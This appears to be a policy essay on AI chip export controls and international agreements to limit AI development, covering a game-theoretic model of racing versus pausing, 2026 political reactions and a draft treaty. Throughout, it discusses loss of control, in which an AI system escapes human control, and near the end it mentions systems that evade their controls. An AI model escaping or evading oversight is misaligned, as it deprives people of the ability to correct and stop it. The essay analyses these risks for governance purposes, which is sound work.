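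The Soviet Union did depend on other countries in some industries. A study of the chemical sector found that imported plants left managers relying on foreign help. At one plant, managers made British exporters rewrite the instruction "open valve A" as "open valve A using both hands, three times counterclockwise".

Selling technology to the Soviet Union may have prolonged its dependence, but China has been much better at learning from what it buys, and sales there have often helped create a competitor. Foreign companies transferred technology to Chinese partners for decades, and China now supplies about 80 percent of the world's lithium-ion batteries and a similar share of global solar cell exports.

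China's dependence on American chips is also useful to Washington only if Washington is willing to cut off the supply. Suppose chip sales improve China's AI by 10 units, after allowing for the harm they do to Huawei, and a sudden cut-off at a critical moment would set it back by 30. Selling then makes sense only if the chance of a cut-off at that moment is greater than one in three. Washington's retreat over the H20 after China restricted rare earth exports makes such a cut-off look less likely. A government that tires of enforcing controls may also be unable to use the dependence that sales are supposed to create.

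Advocates of selling AI chips to China can fairly reply that the chips become outdated too quickly for China to stockpile enough to escape a long cut-off, as Belfield notes. The October 2022 controls hurt Chinese developers because those developers had relied on Nvidia. But the harm came from ending the sales, so it supports building dependence as preparation for controls rather than as a substitute for them.

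The sales record gives little support to the argument that selling chips to China keeps it dependent on American technology. Beijing funded its own chip industry even when Nvidia dominated the Chinese market before the controls. Chinese officials later kept out most of the H200s that Washington had approved, although private companies wanted them.

David Sacks also warned that much of the developing world could be running Huawei's systems and DeepSeek's models within five years. That is a reason to sell American chips in countries such as Brazil or Indonesia, which does not require selling any to China. For now, Huawei's supply shortage also limits how many chips it can export.

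### When the rival is part of the agreement

Fear of China can strengthen a coalition that withholds chips from it. The same fear has a different effect on a restraint agreement, in which members limit their own AI development.

If the United States and its allies agreed on limits without China, every delay to an American or European model would appear to help China. Belfield wants democratic countries to avoid being held back by safety rules that others ignore, and he recognises that an international AI agency including China could reduce this problem. The more the allies feared China, the more pressure they would feel to relax their own limits, even as they tightened controls on chips.

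Bringing China in would remove that complaint, but Belfield names three obstacles: general hostility between the two countries, Chinese objections to the chip controls, and concern in the United States and allied countries about Chinese espionage. He therefore thinks an agency of American allies is more likely. The denial coalition itself causes the second obstacle, because China has little reason to trust a partner that is trying to hold back its chip industry.

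Suspicion would also affect how each side interpreted the evidence. Suppose inspectors find unusually high electricity use at 90 percent of data centres that break an agreement and at 10 percent of those that obey it, and then find it at a Chinese site. By Bayes' rule, an American government that previously put the chance of cheating there at 5 percent would raise it to 32 percent. One that started at 40 percent would raise it to 86 percent. A trusting government would probably ask for an explanation, while a suspicious one might restart its own programme. China would face the same problem when judging American data centres.

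A country that fears its rival's AI has much to gain from a limit that the rival obeys, so L rises. G also rises, because secretly building the system first would protect the country from its rival. If L and G rose equally, the incentive to comply would stay the same as long as each side trusted the other. Suspicion weakens that incentive, because a country that believes its rival is already cheating expects little benefit from continuing to comply.

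Verification can make up for some of the missing trust. Soviet objections to on-site inspection blocked arms control for years. The superpowers reached agreements in the early 1970s by relying on satellites and other methods that did not need the other side's cooperation. Satellites can count missile silos and find large data centres, but they cannot show what the chips inside are computing. An AI agreement would therefore need more cooperation between the rivals than those treaties did.

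The chip controls could still help bring about an agreement if Washington offered to relax them in return. Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement would work this way, giving China something to gain from inspections. But the offer would be credible only if Washington were willing to send its best chips to the country it feared most, and in December 2026 Congress was moving to forbid that.

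## Whether fear of losing control of AI holds an agreement together

A country that fears its rival's AI may try to protect itself by building the same system first. That would not protect it from loss of control, in which an AI system acts against human wishes and nobody can stop it, because such a system could harm the country that built it as badly as any other. Sanctioned oil posed no comparable danger to the refiners who bought it.

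This shared danger lowers G, the gain from defecting. Suppose that a defector would gain V from building a powerful system safely and lose H if the system escaped control, which has probability r. Then

G = (1 − r) × V − r × H

If H is nine times V, the gain falls to zero when r reaches 10 percent. The defector runs this risk whether or not inspectors catch it. But its decision depends on its own estimate of r. A government that trusts its own laboratories and thinks its rival's are careless may still want to build first.

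### A game about pausing

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when two states would pause work on superintelligence out of self-interest. Each state chooses once, either to race or to pause. Four variables determine which choice is better:

- The capability gap (Δ) is the front-runner's lead over the laggard in computing power, research and wealth. It is zero if they are level.
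- The winner's advantage (W) is the share of the prize that the loser misses. It is 0 if both benefit equally and 1 if the winner takes everything.
- The cost of uncontrolled AI (C) is the harm from a catastrophe, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1. Both states suffer it, whichever of them built the system.
- Technological uncertainty (σ) reflects doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence and what it would take. The higher it is, the less a lead reveals about who will win.

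A state that pauses puts safety first and causes no catastrophe if it wins, while a state that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of losing control. Roussel and colleagues chose this figure after reviewing surveys in which 38 to 51 percent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome. But racing also adds 0.15 to a state's capability. If two states are equally capable and σ is 0.1, a state that races against a pausing rival raises its chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent.

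The table applies the paper's formulas to two level states when the winner takes everything. It gives the payoff that one state can expect.

| | C = 1 | C = 3 | C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races and its rival pauses | 0.57 | 0.33 | −0.53 |
| It pauses and its rival races | 0.06 | −0.19 | −1.04 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.03 | −1.08 |

When C is 1, the case called Preemption, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does. When C is 3, each prefers to pause if its rival pauses and to race if its rival races. This case is called Trust because the result depends on what each expects the other to do. When C is 10, the case called Safe Harmony, each state pauses whatever the other does.

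The fourth outcome, Subversion, requires a clear front-runner. The front-runner pauses because it fears a catastrophe and is likely to win anyway, but the laggard races because the pause gives it a chance to overtake.

### Why close rivals race

Between evenly matched rivals, a little extra speed can decide who wins, while pausing alone does little for safety. If both states race, the chance of a catastrophe is 15 percent. If one pauses, the other wins 82 percent of the time, so the chance of a catastrophe falls only to about 12 percent. The pausing state cuts its own chance of winning from 50 to 18 percent to reduce the danger by less than three percentage points.

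Breaking a joint pause, by contrast, raises the danger from zero to 12 percent. Fear of a catastrophe therefore does much more to prevent the first defection than to stop others from following. An AI agreement could be especially vulnerable to the contagion that Drezner describes in sanctions coalitions, because members gain little safety by staying after a major power leaves.

The next table shows how the outcome depends on the front-runner's lead, again with W at 1 and σ at 0.1.

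| Lead (Δ) | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C below 1.6 | C from 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | C above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | C below 2.8 | C from 2.8 to 4.3 | Never | C above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | C below 1.4 | Never | C from 1.4 to 3.6 | C above 3.6 |

Two evenly matched states may race at any C up to 8.9, even though both would prefer a joint pause once C passes 1.6. A small lead makes a joint pause harder to start, because racing would raise the trailing state's chance of winning from 27 to 62 percent. With a lead of 0.2, the trailing state can't catch up by racing, so the leader can pause at a much lower C.

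Sharing the prize makes restraint easier. If W falls from 1 to 0.7, level states will accept a joint pause once C reaches 0.8 instead of 1.6. Doubling the uncertainty, σ, also lowers the threshold for a joint pause to 0.8, and it lowers the threshold for Safe Harmony from 8.9 to 2.2. But doubt about whether superintelligence is possible will probably shrink as AI improves, which could make a pause harder to sustain even if governments are as afraid as before.

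### What the game leaves out

The thresholds depend heavily on the assumed 15 percent risk. Roussel and colleagues note that median forecasts for human extinction are often nearer 5 percent. If racing were just as fast but carried a 5 percent risk, level states would need a C of 6.8 rather than 1.6 to accept a joint pause.

In this game, one state still builds superintelligence and wins the prize even when both "pause", only more carefully. A real agreement might also postpone the prize for decades. If that delay halved the value of a joint pause, the threshold would rise from 1.6 to 3.6, and a government that cared less about the distant future would need to be even more afraid.

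Each state in the game chooses only once, so the game cannot show enforcement fatigue directly. Roussel and colleagues suggest that in a longer game, states might pause until they had more to gain from getting ahead of their rival than from further safety work. They also expect that adding more states would leave less room for a pause.

The two states in the game have the same C, but real governments may disagree about the danger. If they do, an agreement lasts only as long as the least worried of its essential members wants it.

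The analysis also leaves out companies. A company that won the race would keep much of the profit and bear only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe, so it could gain from lobbying for an exception that would be bad for its own country. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that competition within countries, including elections, can pull policy away from the national interest.

### Which will grow faster, the prize or the danger?

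More capable AI would probably be worth more to the winner and do more harm if it escaped control. As in the repeated game, nothing changes if both double, because C compares the harm with the value of a safe win. On the earlier assumptions, level states accept a joint pause if

1 + C ≥ 2.6 × W

Restraint gets harder as the prize (W) grows and easier as the harm (C) grows. W cannot exceed 1, but C has no upper limit in the game, so restraint should eventually prevail if C keeps growing faster than W. In reality, harm also has a limit, because no catastrophe can be worse than everyone's death, though that outcome can become more likely.

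Whether fear holds an agreement together depends on how governments judge AI's value and the danger of losing control of it. They can already observe AI's revenue and its usefulness in cyberattacks, but they have to infer the danger from laboratory tests and minor incidents. Without a serious incident, their estimate of AI's value will probably grow faster than their estimate of the danger.

### How dangerous AI looked in late 2026

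Concern was widespread by the autumn of 2026, including among people who build AI. Executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX had called for slower development, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta wanted to continue at full speed, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). A year earlier, the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, along with tens of thousands of other people, had called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it.

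António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called "runaway artificial intelligence" one of three existential threats (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). He also warned that isolated voluntary pauses would not work if nobody could verify them. In November he asked governments to create a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight and more openness about serious incidents and near misses (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that countries needed common ways to evaluate and verify those risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

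The Paris Call of 9 November names loss of control among the risks its signatories want to reduce. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the first six governments to join: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone had joined by the next day, according to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft also signed. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026).

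US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development. The bill has not become law.

American voters are worried too. In a September poll of 2,140 adults, 64 percent said that AI was developing too quickly and only 8 percent too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Majorities of both Democrats (76 percent) and Republicans (54 percent) said it was too fast. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that most Americans feared AI would act on its own to harm people, but wanted to slow its development rather than stop it. In another survey, more than half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI (Mousicos, 2026, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*).

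About eight in ten adults in the September poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. President Trump nevertheless opposed a slowdown because he feared that China would gain an advantage, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). The poll asked people to rate each goal separately, so it does not show how many would accept slower growth or a Chinese lead in return for more safety.

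### Words and costly commitments

People can warn about AI without giving anything up, so a better sign of fear is what they will sacrifice because of it, such as revenue, secrecy or the freedom to build. The Paris Call asks signatories to give up a little of each. Developers promise to disclose known risks and to maintain ways of shutting down their models, even during training and internal use. Signatories also recognise the value of sharing information about incidents in which people lose control of AI. But the declaration sets no shared limits on risk, as Stanciuc notes, so a company could honour it and still train the most powerful model it can afford.

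The agreement Trump reached with technology executives in September relied mainly on self-regulation. The proposed US ban would cost far more, but so far it binds no one.

Even so, a laboratory that calls for a slowdown while it keeps building may be sincere. In the Trust outcome, a state that fears a catastrophe still races if it expects its rival to race. Unilateral restraint is therefore too strict a test of sincerity. A better test is whether a government or company would accept limits that also applied to its rivals, with inspectors to check compliance.

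By that standard, governments' commitments remain weak. The Paris Call contains no such limits, and neither of the two leading AI powers signed it. Within a week, EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026) reported that the United States had agreed with eight partners to protect AI technology and supply chains from risks involving China. The United States may have had other objections to the Paris text, but it evidently found it easier to cooperate against a rival than against a shared danger.

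### A draft agreement meant to last for decades

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) describe what a full commitment might involve. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group that considers superintelligence a threat to human survival.

Their draft would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, a twentieth of what OpenAI used for GPT-4. Runs above 10²² would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Countries would have 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into monitored facilities. A cluster at that limit would take about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations.

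Several provisions would give members reasons to keep enforcing:

- Members could buy AI chips from one another, but outsiders normally could not. A country that left would lose its supply.
- The United States and China would each run an independent verification effort, so neither would have to trust the other or an international agency. Whistleblowers and their families could receive asylum.
- The two powers could cap annual chip production to prevent a member from building up enough computing power to leave and race ahead. This could slow the shrinking of the response window that Gan describes.
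- Violators could face sanctions or lose their hardware. As a last resort, other members could sabotage or attack a forbidden project.

A council initially made up of the United States and China would govern the agreement by consensus. Neither could loosen the rules alone, which would prevent a reversal like Washington's decision on the H200. But either could block an unannounced inspection of its own sites. Inspectors would still monitor declared facilities, and each country's intelligence services would look for secret ones. If they found one, the only option left might be to attack a nuclear-armed power, and few governments would believe that threat.

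The veto also makes it hard to tighten the rules. Better methods have cut the computing needed to reach a given level of AI capability about threefold each year. The draft restricts research to stop this, but if the requirement still fell by a factor of 1.5 a year, then after ten years a training run at the legal limit would achieve as much as one 58 times larger would have at the start. The agency's head could lower the limit in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both powers approved it. A member tired of enforcing the agreement could therefore let it weaken by refusing to update it.

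Members could also use exceptions to get around the limits. The agency could permit larger training runs for medicine, self-driving cars and other uses that it considered safe, unless a council member objected. As in CoCom, that veto would do little to prevent exceptions if every member wanted them.

The draft is meant to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. Possible conditions for ending it include years of success at solving alignment problems (making AI systems reliably pursue what people intend) and a consensus that the methods would work for superintelligence. Visible progress towards those conditions could reassure members that their sacrifices had a purpose, but members who wanted to leave could also argue that the conditions had already been met.

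Scher and colleagues admit that governments lack the political will for such an agreement, but expect leaders to find it once they understand the danger. That might explain how an agreement begins, but it explains less convincingly why a later government, facing different voters and more valuable AI, would keep upholding it. They also recognise that leaders may one day compare the risk of a rival's secret project with the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

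### Quiet years and accidents

Fear may fade slowly during years without an accident and return suddenly after one. Even under an agreement, people would keep using existing AI systems, and some could cause serious incidents. A year without a serious incident would be weak evidence that AI is less dangerous than people feared.

Suppose an official initially thinks AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control. The chance of a serious incident each year is 10 percent if AI is hard to control and 1 percent if it is easy. After ten years without an incident, Bayes' rule lowers the official's belief that AI is hard to control from 50 to 28 percent. If an incident occurs in the eleventh year, that belief jumps to 79 percent. The numbers are illustrative, but the official's belief will follow the same pattern of gradual decline and sudden increase whenever incidents are rare and much more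 likely if AI is hard to control.

Crises have sometimes helped governments agree. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere in August 1963, ten months after the Cuban missile crisis, although they had been negotiating for years. They left out underground tests, which were hard to detect. But the resolve that follows a crisis may not last. The export rules that Congress tightened after the Silicon Graphics scandal soon began to loosen again.

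An AI accident could also destroy an agreement. If a system escaped from a secret Chinese project, for example, the United States would learn both that AI was dangerous and that China had cheated, and it might restart its own programme. An accident at a declared site monitored by inspectors from both countries would be less divisive. In the worst case, the first accident serious enough to persuade everyone of the danger would be one from which nobody could recover.

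Near misses could sustain fear of losing control without a disaster. If laboratories had to report every case in which a system evaded its controls, members would have regular evidence of the danger. Companies have reason to hide such cases, so reporting would need whistleblower protections and penalties for concealment. But frequent reports of minor incidents might make the public complacent, particularly if each incident ended harmlessly.
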